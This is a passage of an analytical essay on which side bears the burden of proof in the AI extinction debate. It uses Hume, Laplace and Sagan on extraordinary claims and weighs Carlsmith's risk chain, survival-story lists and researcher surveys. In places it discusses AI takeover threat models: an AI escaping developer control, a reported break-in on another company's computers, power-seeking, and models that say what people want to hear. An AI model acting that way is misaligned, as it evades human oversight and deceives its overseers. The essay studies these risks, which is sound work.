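Narayanan and Kapoor's main case does not depend on those scares. In *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society a great deal. They also accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that a more capable system automatically gains more power. They argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early and go back for redesign.

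This process is slow. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and workers. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, since mistakes on real roads can kill people. In the meantime, people can restrict what AI systems can access, monitor them and install automatic shut-offs.

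Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the precautions could do harm. Confining powerful AI to a few organisations might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the restriction would concentrate power and make misuse by those organisations more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would start with measures that help either way, such as transparency and stronger defences against hacking. Their objection is serious, and people who propose such restrictions have to answer it even if they are right about the risk.

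The essay combines a description of AI today, a prediction and a policy recommendation, and each needs its own support. Narayanan and Kapoor call the prediction their median outcome, roughly the middle of the range they think possible, and they attach no probabilities to it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could therefore agree with the whole forecast. The forecast may well describe the most likely future, but it cannot show that the worst outcomes are improbable enough to ignore.

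The word "normal" also makes their view sound like the one that needs no defence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. A technology could spread slowly for years and still end up unlike any before it.

Which side can claim the default position depends mostly on whether AI needs people's permission to do harm. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that a human attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A system that escaped its developers' control would not have to wait either. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody had decided to trust an OpenAI model with another company's computers. The break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe, and careless precautions made it easier, but it did not depend on the slow process of adoption. Kapoor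 and Narayanan would rely on outside defences to stop such a system, and how well those would work against a much more capable one is an open question.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does disastrous things its developers never intended, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports that objection, because astronomers took more measurements without first having to show that it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to make reducing uncertainty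 a priority, so the two sides may be closer here than their titles suggest.

They also make testable predictions, for example that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A model that clearly did much better at both would give them a reason to reconsider.

### Two meanings of "default"

MIRI calls human extinction the "default outcome" if governments do not halt the development of superintelligence, and its research leaders put the probability above 90%. They are forecasting what will happen if nobody intervenes, in the sense that milk left out of the fridge goes sour by default. A default *position* is a presumption. The shared word does not make MIRI's forecast a presumption, and a probability above 90% needs a lot of evidence.

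MIRI gives reasons for its default claim. Its researchers had already written in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) that superintelligent agents would "by default" have incentives to take resources that people use, since resources help with almost any goal. To get from there to extinction, MIRI must also show that developers will fail to give the system good goals. It compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like junk food. It adds that most of the goals an AI system could have would be bad for us, much as most lottery tickets lose.

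The lottery comparison is the weaker of the two. Yampolskiy's survey includes the objection that developers do not pick an AI at random from all possible minds, but keep the versions that are better at understanding and doing what people want. Yampolskiy replies that better does not mean perfect, as the poor quality of most software shows. That is true, but the 90% then depends on how often and how badly training goes wrong, which we cannot learn by counting possible goals.

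MIRI also has a default in the other sense, a rule that nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it won't destroy us. Someone who puts extinction at 5% could accept that rule because so much is at stake. Someone else could agree with MIRI's forecast but reject the rule because she thinks no government could enforce it. So a campaigner who says "doom is the default, so you have to prove we'd survive" has gone from a forecast to a rule without giving an argument. An optimist makes the same mistake if he says that technology usually turns out well, so companies may go ahead until someone proves otherwise.

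### Arguing about priors instead

Some people would rather drop the phrase "burden of proof" and have each side state its prior and the reasons for it. A critic of a pause in AI development might then say, "I start out doubtful, because most attempts to stop a new technology have been mistakes." A supporter might answer that AI is more like an approaching asteroid than like earlier technologies, or that they should both start from what experts recommend. This is usually an improvement, because the supporter can challenge the critic's choice of comparison and both sides have to argue for their positions.

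But the two sides may never agree on a prior. People who start with different estimates of an asteroid's path eventually reach nearly the same answer as they take more measurements. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the same is not true of catastrophes without precedent, so people who start with different priors can still disagree after seeing all the available data. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong records gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, and few changed their minds.

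Sometimes the difference has no practical effect. If a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is worth taking whenever

probability of catastrophe > harm done by the precaution ÷ harm done by the catastrophe

In the earlier example, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a precaution would do 1, so the threshold is 0.1% and both groups should support the precaution. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities in policy against Narayanan and Kapoor, and this example shows how even disputed probabilities can help. If the precaution did 10 units of harm, the threshold would be 1%. The typical AI expert would then favour the precaution and the typical forecaster would oppose it, and knowing each other's priors would not be enough for them to decide what to do.

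In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers also use methods that handle uncertainty without probabilities. With any method, they still need a rule for the time before the two groups agree, if they ever do. Those who want to stop a company bear the practical burden of proof if it may train its next model in the meantime, while the company bears it if it must wait for permission.

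## Working out how much evidence an unlikely claim needs

Most people will believe a walker who says she saw a dog in the local wood, but they will want more than her word if she says she saw a lynx and lynxes died out in that part of the country centuries ago. "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" describes this habit, but it doesn't explain what makes a claim extraordinary or how much evidence is enough. The writers who shaped the rule answered these questions differently.

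### From miracles to alien spacecraft

Benjamin Bayly wrote in 1708 that some very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) gives this as the earliest version it lists. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the best-known early argument for the idea in *Of Miracles* (1748). He reasoned that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that they usually tell the truth, so when a witness reports something that experience has taught us not to expect, we have to weigh our experience of witnesses against our experience of the world.

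If someone told Hume that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that the speaker was lying or mistaken, or that it had really happened. He concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless the testimony's falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event.

Hume distinguished surprising events from miracles. He gives the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well in requiring strong testimony, because frost was unlike anything he had seen. But frost did not contradict the prince's experience, since he had never been anywhere cold. A dead man's return to life would be a miracle because it would contradict what people have seen in every country and every age.

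In the 1810s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed the idea mathematically. His *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated 1902) calls an event extraordinary if it belongs to a very small class of the possible outcomes. A hundred heads in a row is extraordinary because nearly all sequences of a hundred tosses are a jumble of heads and tails. He wrote that "the more extraordinary the event", the more it needs strong proofs, because a lie or a mistake becomes the more likely explanation. On this definition, an event can be extraordinary without breaking any law of nature.

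Marcello Truzzi, an American sociologist, applied the rule to experiments on telepathy and other paranormal claims. His version in *On the Extraordinary* (1978) was "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof." He judged how extraordinary a claim was by comparing it with what existing science would lead us to expect. When parapsychologists protested that their experiments already had stricter controls than most of psychology, he thought the right answer was "Of course!" But he also criticised sceptics who gave little idea of what evidence would change their minds. Rensberger's *Skeptics Criticized on Paranormal Issue* (1978) reports that Truzzi broke with the sceptics' campaign he had helped to start because he thought it put denouncing such claims ahead of investigating them fairly.

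The astronomer Carl Sagan made the rule famous. Mullins (2015) traces his wording to the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977 in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*. Sagan used it again in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and in his television series *Cosmos* (1980), where he was discussing reports of alien spacecraft. Loxton (2012), in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, thinks it roughly true that Sagan paraphrased Truzzi. Sagan's "evidence" improves on Truzzi's "proof", since science seldom proves anything beyond all doubt. However, Sagan never defined "extraordinary", as Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*

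Hume told his readers to weigh the improbability of an event against the improbability of a false report. Sagan's rule, "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," leaves out this comparison, so anyone who finds a claim hard to believe can quote the rule without considering how likely a false report would be.

### Four meanings of "extraordinary"

People call a claim extraordinary for at least four reasons, but only two of them justify asking for more evidence before believing it.

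| Meaning | Example | Does belief need more evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable on present knowledge | My friend's only ticket won the lottery. | Yes |
| Contrary to well-tested laws | This machine runs forever without fuel. | Yes, usually far more |
| Unfamiliar or strange | You have just inhaled part of Julius Caesar's last breath. | No |
| Momentous if true | There is a gas leak in your kitchen. | No |

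A conflict with well-tested laws is an especially strong reason to think a claim improbable, because all the evidence for the laws is also evidence against the claim. A book chapter, also called *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, accepts Sagan's rule for claims that are known to be highly improbable or that contradict well-established science. It calls demanding extraordinary evidence irrational when a claim is "merely amazing or bizarre".

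IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example of Caesar's last breath. Its molecules have since spread evenly through the atmosphere, and there were so many that every breath we take contains about one. This follows from ordinary chemistry, so it needs no new evidence, however absurd it sounds. Truzzi noticed a similar mistake among scientists, many of whom found Bigfoot harder to believe in than telepathy because a monster seems more bizarre. He thought telepathy should be harder to believe in, since it would upset much of psychology, while a new species of ape would change little in zoology.

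A claim's strangeness can still be a clue that it is false. If lynxes had lived in the wood for years, a driver would probably have hit one by now, so local people may find the idea odd because they know of no such accident. But that is an argument about probability, and a sceptic who relies on it should spell it out.

The consequences of a momentous claim affect how sure we need to be before we act on it, as Huw Price argued in the case of the *Challenger*, but they don't make the claim less probable. A smell of gas is enough to make most people believe in a leak, even though a leak could destroy the house. Truzzi came close to confusing consequences with improbability when he ranked paranormal claims by how "revolutionary" they would be. Telepathy needs strong evidence because what we know about brains and senses makes it improbable, not because psychology textbooks would have to be rewritten.

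### Working out the odds

Once a claim has a prior, we can calculate how much evidence it needs. Statisticians call the odds after the evidence the *posterior odds*, and the rule from the medical test was

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the chance that a lynx lives in the wood is 1 in 1,000 before anyone reports seeing it, which makes the prior odds 1 to 999. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 999. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the ratio has to be 19 × 999, or about 19,000. If a lynx had just escaped from a nearby zoo, the prior might be 1 in 10, and much weaker evidence would be enough.

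| Prior | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 171 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | about 19,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 19,000,000 |

An ordinary photograph could reach a ratio of 999. Evidence can never be more than 100% probable if the claim is true, so a high ratio has to come from evidence that would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false. This is the sense in which the evidence has to be "extraordinary". A clear picture of a lynx from an automatic camera in the wood qualifies, provided that nobody could easily have faked it or moved the camera. A blurred picture of something brown does not, because such cameras often take pictures like that of dogs and deer.

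"If the claim were false" covers every other explanation, including fraud and error. Suppose someone guesses hidden cards so well that luck would produce the result only once in a million tries. If cheating or an unnoticed mistake would produce the same result in one in 200 such experiments, the likelihood ratio for telepathy is at most about 200, not a million. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the probability of telepathy would then be at most about 17%.

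Truzzi objected to critics who presume, without evidence, that an experimenter cheated. The calculation accuses no particular experimenter, but he has a point, because the figure of one in 200 needs some support. A critic who raised the figure whenever a better experiment came along could never lose the argument. Truzzi also warned that ruling out the ordinary explanations would not establish telepathy, which would still have to compete with other extraordinary explanations of the same result.

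### When ten reports count as one

Weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose ten walkers each report seeing a lynx, and each report is only twice as likely if a lynx is there as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios to get a combined ratio of 1,024, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to just over 50%. Fifteen such reports would give a ratio of 32,768 and a probability of about 97%.

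Reports are independent if, once we know whether a lynx is in the wood, learning of one report doesn't change how likely we think another is. Reports from ten walkers who all saw the same large ginger cat at dusk are not independent, nor are reports from ten people who repeat one post from the village website. Ten such reports together may have a ratio of only about 2, which leaves the probability at 0.2%. If the ten reports came from five separate sightings, each reported twice, the ratio would be 32 and the probability about 3%. An argument that rests on "ten separate lines of evidence" can therefore fail if the ten share one source or one mistake.

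Laplace showed how strongly agreement between independent witnesses can support a claim. In his example, someone draws one number from a hundred, and two witnesses say it was number 2. One tells the truth nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. The probability that they are right is 2,079 in 2,080, because two liars would seldom choose the same wrong number by chance. Laplace added the condition that the witnesses have no "secret agreement". He also considered a story passed along a chain of twenty people. If each person repeats it correctly nine times in ten, the chance that it reaches the end unchanged is less than one in eight, compared with nine in ten for a single witness.

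### Richard Price and the lottery

In 1767 the Welsh minister and mathematician Richard Price published a reply to Hume. He pointed out that any particular lottery result is very improbable before the draw, yet people rightly believe the result when a newspaper prints it. If testimony about improbable events were worthless, nobody could learn who had won.

Laplace showed that the same witness can make one unlikely claim probable and leave another improbable, even when both have the same prior. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten sees a number drawn from a thousand and says it was 79. The prior for 79 was 1 in 1,000, but his report raises the probability to 90%. The same witness then sees a ball drawn from an urn of 999 black balls and one white one, and says it was white. The prior is again 1 in 1,000, but his report raises the probability to only 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%.

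The two cases differ because a liar has more false answers to choose from in the first. If the number was not 79, he could have named any of 999 wrong numbers, so he would rarely have picked 79. If the ball was black, the only lie he could tell was that it was white. His report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8,991 for the number and only 9 for the ball. A newspaper's report of a lottery result is like the first case, so it is much stronger evidence than it looks.

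Richard Price was right that an ordinary source can establish a very improbable event, and Hume was wrong to suggest that testimony always loses force as the fact becomes more unusual. But the lottery example doesn't refute Hume's maxim. Hume told us to weigh the improbability of the event against the improbability of a false report, and a newspaper would be very unlikely to print the exact winning number by mistake.

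The witness's motives matter too. If he had bet on 79 and would announce it in one of every nine lies, the probability that he was right would fall from 90% to 7.5%. Laplace used the same idea against Pascal's argument that people should obey witnesses who promise an infinity of happy lives, however doubtful the witnesses are. People who lie to win converts have a reason to promise as much as possible. The probability that the promise is true therefore falls as the promise grows, and the infinite reward cancels out of the calculation. The same reasoning gives the victim of Pascal's mugging a reason to refuse the mugger.

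### Earman's criticism of Hume

In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher John Earman says he thinks Hume's maxim is true but isn't very informative. Asking whether the falsehood of the testimony would be "more miraculous" than the event is just asking whether the event is more probable than not, given the testimony. The maxim doesn't give us a way to find out. This criticism seems fair, although the maxim is still useful to people who judge a strange story only by whether the witness seems honest.

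Earman also attacks Hume's claim that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against miracles. If that means a miracle has a prior probability of zero, no evidence could make us believe in one, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A limited number of observations cannot justify so much confidence. Laplace counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history, and calculated from that record alone that the odds of another sunrise were 1,826,214 to one, which still leaves some room for contrary evidence. He thought someone who understood why the sun rises could be far more certain.

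Hume was less stubborn than this objection suggests. He would have believed that the whole earth went dark for eight days from 1 January 1600 if writers in every language agreed that it had and travellers everywhere brought home the same story. But he would have suspected a trick if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died that day, been buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three more years. He thought the darkness was somewhat credible because nature showed other signs of decay. It is also easier to fake a queen's death than to give the whole world the same false memory.

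Earman's most important point is that enough independent witnesses can overcome any prior above zero, as long as each one is more likely to report a miracle if it happened than if it didn't. For example, suppose one ball in a million is white, and Laplace's witnesses, who each tell the truth nine times in ten, say that someone drew it. One witness leaves the probability at about 1 in 100,000, but seven independent witnesses raise it to about 83%.

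Hume's best reply is in the second half of his essay, where he argues that real witnesses to miracles are seldom like this. People enjoy being amazed, and religious feeling can make honest people see what they hope to see. Seven members of one congregation may share the same hopes and rumours, so their reports are not independent and might count for little more than one. Parsons (2019), in *Hume's Beautiful Argument*, admires the argument for its simplicity and power, though he acknowledges that many philosophers have judged it harshly. Hume's argument survives Earman's criticism better as a rule for weighing a report than as a proof that no report could be good enough.

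### Deming on unorthodox science

Deming is less worried about miracles than about scientists who use the rule to dismiss new ideas. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period, the Younger Dryas. Their evidence included tiny glass spheres, traces of widespread fire and unusual amounts of the metal iridium in sediments of the right age. Two critics called the impact an "extraordinary claim" that needed extraordinary evidence, and warned that such "spectacular stories" use up science's credibility. Deming objects that considering alternative theories is part of science.

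He is right that "spectacular" is the wrong test. Comets and asteroids do hit the Earth, so an impact would not break any law of nature. The critics could reasonably have argued that large impacts are rare, or that something more common could explain the glass and the iridium, and the geologists could have responded to either argument.

Deming's definition is much too narrow, however. He calls a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations directly contradict it, and he defines extraordinary evidence as a larger number of observations in its favour. On this definition, if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations of lead floating to show that it can float. He attributes this approach to Hume, who does tell readers to subtract the smaller number of observations from the larger. But Hume was willing to believe in eight days of darkness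 despite thousands of years of daylight, so he can't have been relying on counting alone.

The definition also makes it too easy to escape the rule. Deming says that cold fusion would not be extraordinary unless the experiment had failed many times under conditions "identical in all respects". By that standard, no new perpetual-motion machine would be extraordinary either, because its inventor could always say that its exact design had never been tested. We doubt the machine because many different observations support conservation of energy, which applies to the new design too. Deming compares cold fusion to the aeroplane, which was also new, but the aeroplane broke no physical law, and people could already see that birds, which are heavier than air, could fly.

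He also complains that Truzzi's definition, which calls a thing extraordinary when it is "unexpected", is subjective. That is unfair, because Truzzi separated personal surprise from what scientific theory predicts and asked scientists to use the second. People can still disagree about what theory predicts, but they can use evidence to argue about it. The NESS's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007) similarly bases the rule on the fact that "we know stuff", so a sceptic who invokes it ought to be able to name the knowledge they are relying on.

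### What the rule requires

The rule applies to sceptics as well as to the people they doubt. A sceptic who calls a claim extraordinary should explain what makes it improbable and roughly how improbable it is. Saying "I would need a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, and so far I see about ten" tells the other side how much more evidence is needed, which just calling the claim extraordinary does not.

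Many modest pieces of evidence can establish an improbable claim without a spectacular discovery, provided they are independent. People who make such a claim also have to consider how else the evidence could have come about. For example, a zoologist with a photograph of a lynx should expect questions about who had access to the camera, and should not take them as an insult.

In *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, So8res thinks the less famous companion rule stated in the title probably matters more in daily life, because people are tempted to ask for extraordinary evidence of ordinary things they would rather not believe. For example, a dog owner who hears from three neighbours that his dog has been chasing sheep has enough evidence to believe it without a video.

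The rule doesn't determine how sure we need to be. The zoologist may want 95% confidence before announcing that lynxes have returned, but a farmer with lambs in the next field could sensibly bring the lambs indoors at 5%.

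## Deciding which claim about AI is the extraordinary one

When deciding what to believe, a claim is extraordinary if it is improbable given what people already know. Some critics think "AI will kill everyone" fits that definition. Some people who fear AI think "humans will stay in control of machines far more capable than themselves" fits it better. Each side should explain why the other's claim is improbable.

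### Calling catastrophe extraordinary

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that animals evolved to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no wants and will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

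Andreessen is right that a machine need not share the appetites evolution gave us, but a chess program without appetites will still take your queen because that helps it win. MIRI worries that a much more capable system would likewise treat human interference as an obstacle to whatever it was doing. Andreessen answers that people control AI, but that is the claim in dispute.

"Category error" is also a very strong charge. Worrying that the number seven is jealous would be a category error, and no evidence could make that worry reasonable. To say the same of worries about AI, Andreessen would have to be almost certain that no future system will act as though it had goals of its own. He can't get that certainty from the history of animal evolution, because developers deliberately train AI systems to pursue goals.

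Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue more carefully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment, and that present AI does none of these things to us. People supply AI's electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive, much as we have reason to keep the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories could all run without people. Automating them all would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step, or "checkpoint".

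AI's dependence on human labour is a good argument against extinction in the next few years. Anyone who predicts extinction by 2030 should explain how the AI would keep itself running without people. The argument weakens over a longer period, because companies are trying to automate this kind of work. Automating it is a checkpoint that protects people only if they stop there, and a firm that automates a factory to save money will not see it as a warning. Dependence also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since humans have ruined many of the forests and fisheries they depend on.

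Richards and colleagues add that most AI researchers would not want to bomb data centres or regulate AI like nuclear weapons, and infer that these researchers must think extinction is a remote prospect. But someone could put the risk at 5% and still oppose bombing data centres. Researchers' views on regulation may also have changed since the article appeared in 2023. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

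David Shapiro, a writer who used to work on AI safety, invokes Sagan's rule by name in *Why the AI Safety Doomers are Still Lost* (2025). He calls the claim "AI will probably kill everyone" extraordinary, and that claim is much stronger than saying the risk deserves attention. He reports that in his own experiments he could easily give an AI whatever values he wanted. He also suggests asking Claude or ChatGPT whether it cares about human life, and says that it does.

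A model that cared about human life would say it did, but so would one that had merely learned what people like to hear, which puts the likelihood ratio of that answer close to 1. Shapiro's experiments are better evidence, though they involved systems much weaker than the ones people fear, and a model that will take on any values will take on bad ones too. He also objects that nobody has a good record of predicting how an uninvented technology will work. That is a fair point, but it counts against a confident forecast of benevolent AI as much as against a detailed story like *AI 2027*.

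### Calling safety extraordinary

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer blake8086 turned the rule against the claim that AI is safe, in another post called *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*. The post rests on five "axioms": AI gets better and never worse; intelligence always helps; no one knows how to align AI; resources are finite, so AI will compete with us for them; and nobody can stop an AI more intelligent than people. If all five hold, the claim that AI is dangerous is ordinary and the claim that it is safe is extreme.

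Readers raised good objections in the comments. Jiro pointed out that every rational person thinks their own conclusion follows from the evidence, so by this test nobody would count their own claim as extraordinary. TAG argued that a product has to do roughly what its users want, so developers already align commercial AI well enough to sell it and might keep doing so as the systems improve in small steps.

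Calling the five statements axioms also hides how much they assert, because "always", "never" and "no one can" cover every case. If a reader gave each statement an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. A 33% chance of catastrophe would be alarming, but it wouldn't make safety the extraordinary claim.

A better version of the argument is that predicting that humans will keep control means predicting that every developer will keep control of every system, however capable, for as long as anyone builds them. That is a lot to expect without reasons. Critics can answer that less capable people routinely control more capable ones, as when shareholders dismiss managers who understand the business far better than they do. But courts and police back the shareholders, and a manager cannot outwit all of them at once. Whether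 our institutions could hold a superintelligence to the same rules is an open question, so neither side can claim that its answer is the ordinary one.

A third reader thought optimism was the odd position because most people already believe AI is dangerous. There is some support for this. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But people can want AI to slow down because they worry about jobs or scams, and a belief can be improbable even if most people hold it.

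### What is AI like?

People usually base their prior on a reference class, the set of past cases they think the new one resembles, and often don't state the comparison. Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. When Koçak and colleagues had language models reconstruct his argument, the models had to supply a missing premise. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, which is that AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies.

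At least four classes turn up regularly in the debate.

| Reference class | What it suggests | How AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Extinction is very improbable, since no invention has caused it. | Most inventions do nothing unless a person uses them. |
| Predicted apocalypses | The warning is probably false, like all the earlier ones. | The earlier prophets mostly had no technical evidence. |
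| Displaced species | The less capable species loses control and sometimes dies out. | No other species designed us or chose our training. |
| Dangerous engineering projects | Early failures are common and later ones are rare. | Engineers learned from failures that humanity survived. |

Andreessen has made the second comparison, likening people who fear AI to an apocalypse cult. The record of such predictions does show that people are quick to believe in the end of the world, so a prediction alone is weak evidence. But the past failures don't show that the chance is negligible. By the method Laplace used for sunrises, after a hundred failed predictions in a row, the next would still have a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. The record is also less informative than it looks, because anyone alive to examine it will find that every past prediction of extinction failed, however dangerous the past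 was.

Richards and colleagues attack the comparison with displaced species. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than a plant. They conclude that superior intelligence is not what usually drives extinctions. This is true but not very reassuring, since it also shows that a mass extinction can happen without intelligence or malice. A better objection is that humans have kept many species alive, including cows, dogs and wheat, because they are useful to us. The history of other species is much better evidence that we might lose control than that we would die out.

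An example from engineering is the space shuttle, which flew 135 times and lost its crew on two flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. That is close to what the engineers told Feynman and much higher than the managers' figure, so builders of new and complicated machines can be far too confident. But 1 in 68 is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because a failed AI system, like a failed shuttle, would usually do limited damage.

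None of these classes is the correct one. Any event belongs to indefinitely many classes, and we can't choose among them by counting past cases. We can, however, ask why the cases in a class turned out as they did, and whether the same reason applies to AI. Most inventions were harmless to humanity as a whole partly because they did nothing on their own. That reason applies well to a program that suggests the next word in an email, but less well to an agent that works unsupervised for days.

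People who can't choose between reference classes can divide their confidence among them. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI belongs with ordinary technologies, for which she puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000, and gives the other 10% to the displaced species, for which she puts it at 30%. Her overall prior is about 3%, nearly all of it from the comparison she thinks is probably wrong. To get a negligible prior, she would have to be very confident that the frightening comparison is mistaken. But anyone who wants her to keep 10% on that comparison should give her a reason, because otherwise she would have to include every frightening analogy in the calculation.

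### Chains and lists

Another way to reach an estimate is to break the claim into parts. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the danger into a chain of six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had already happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities. | 65% |
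| They have strong incentives to build it. | 80% |
| It is much harder to make such AI aligned than to make it merely attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great harm. | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Multiplying probabilities in this way is still common.

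A long chain of steps tends to produce a low probability. Each step looks open to doubt, and a cautious person may lower each estimate a little without noticing how much this lowers the product. Six steps at 90% give 53%, at 80% they give 26%, and at 70% they give 12%. People also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If companies had already built misaligned systems that seek power, the chance of those systems succeeding might be much higher than it seems now. A chain also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's table, for example, leaves out terrorists using an obedient AI to make a pathogen.

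Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list the ways humanity might survive:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Any one of four conditions would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, but each faces its own difficulty. A scientific barrier to powerful AI would have to hold despite the money and talent going into the field. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country would gain by cheating. Peaceful coexistence could fail because AI and humans may compete for the same resources, and AI may resist our plans to control it. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

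Humanity is destroyed only if all four escapes fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, again assuming at each stage that the earlier ones have failed. They do this calculation for several imaginary people.

| Person | Chance that each escape works (barrier, ban, goals, oversight) | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
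| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%, because the strong optimist's numbers are hard to defend. Someone who gives the first two escapes a combined 80% chance still has a 20% chance of facing extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, she must then be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight. These figures aren't comparable to Hubinger's estimate for extinction within ten years, because they cover a few thousand years and count as "destruction" a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

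A list of escapes can easily leave some out. A fifth escape with a 50% chance of working would halve every figure in the last column, and humanity has sometimes got through crises for reasons nobody listed beforehand. Cappelen and colleagues allow for "other survival stories" but leave readers to add them. They also say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. The approach usefully brings the sceptics' assumptions into the open, but a sceptic may reasonably think that one of several escapes will work without knowing which, just as someone who fears AI may expect a disaster without knowing its exact form.

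The chain and the list are the same calculation. The believer in alignment could have described four steps towards disaster: AI will become powerful (90%), nobody will ban it (80%), its goals will conflict with ours (50%) and oversight will fail (60%). That also comes to 21.6%. The results differ in practice because people give low probabilities to whatever they are asked to imagine. Someone who answers "30%" to each of four steps towards disaster gets a risk of 0.8%. If she answers "30%" to each of four ways of surviving, she gets 24%, about thirty times as much. It is therefore worth doing the calculation both ways. A person who gives oversight a 30% chance of working and a 30% chance of failing has left 40% unassigned, and should decide how to divide it before giving an estimate.

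### What AI researchers think

Surveys of researchers are another kind of evidence. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

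If AI is on course for a catastrophe, the people who build it would have a fair chance of noticing, so we would expect many of them to be worried. If it isn't, researchers might still give a median estimate of 5%, because they read the same alarming books as everyone else and 5% is a natural answer from someone who doesn't know but doesn't want to say zero. A likelihood ratio of about 2 therefore seems generous enough, and it would raise a prior of 1% to about 2%.

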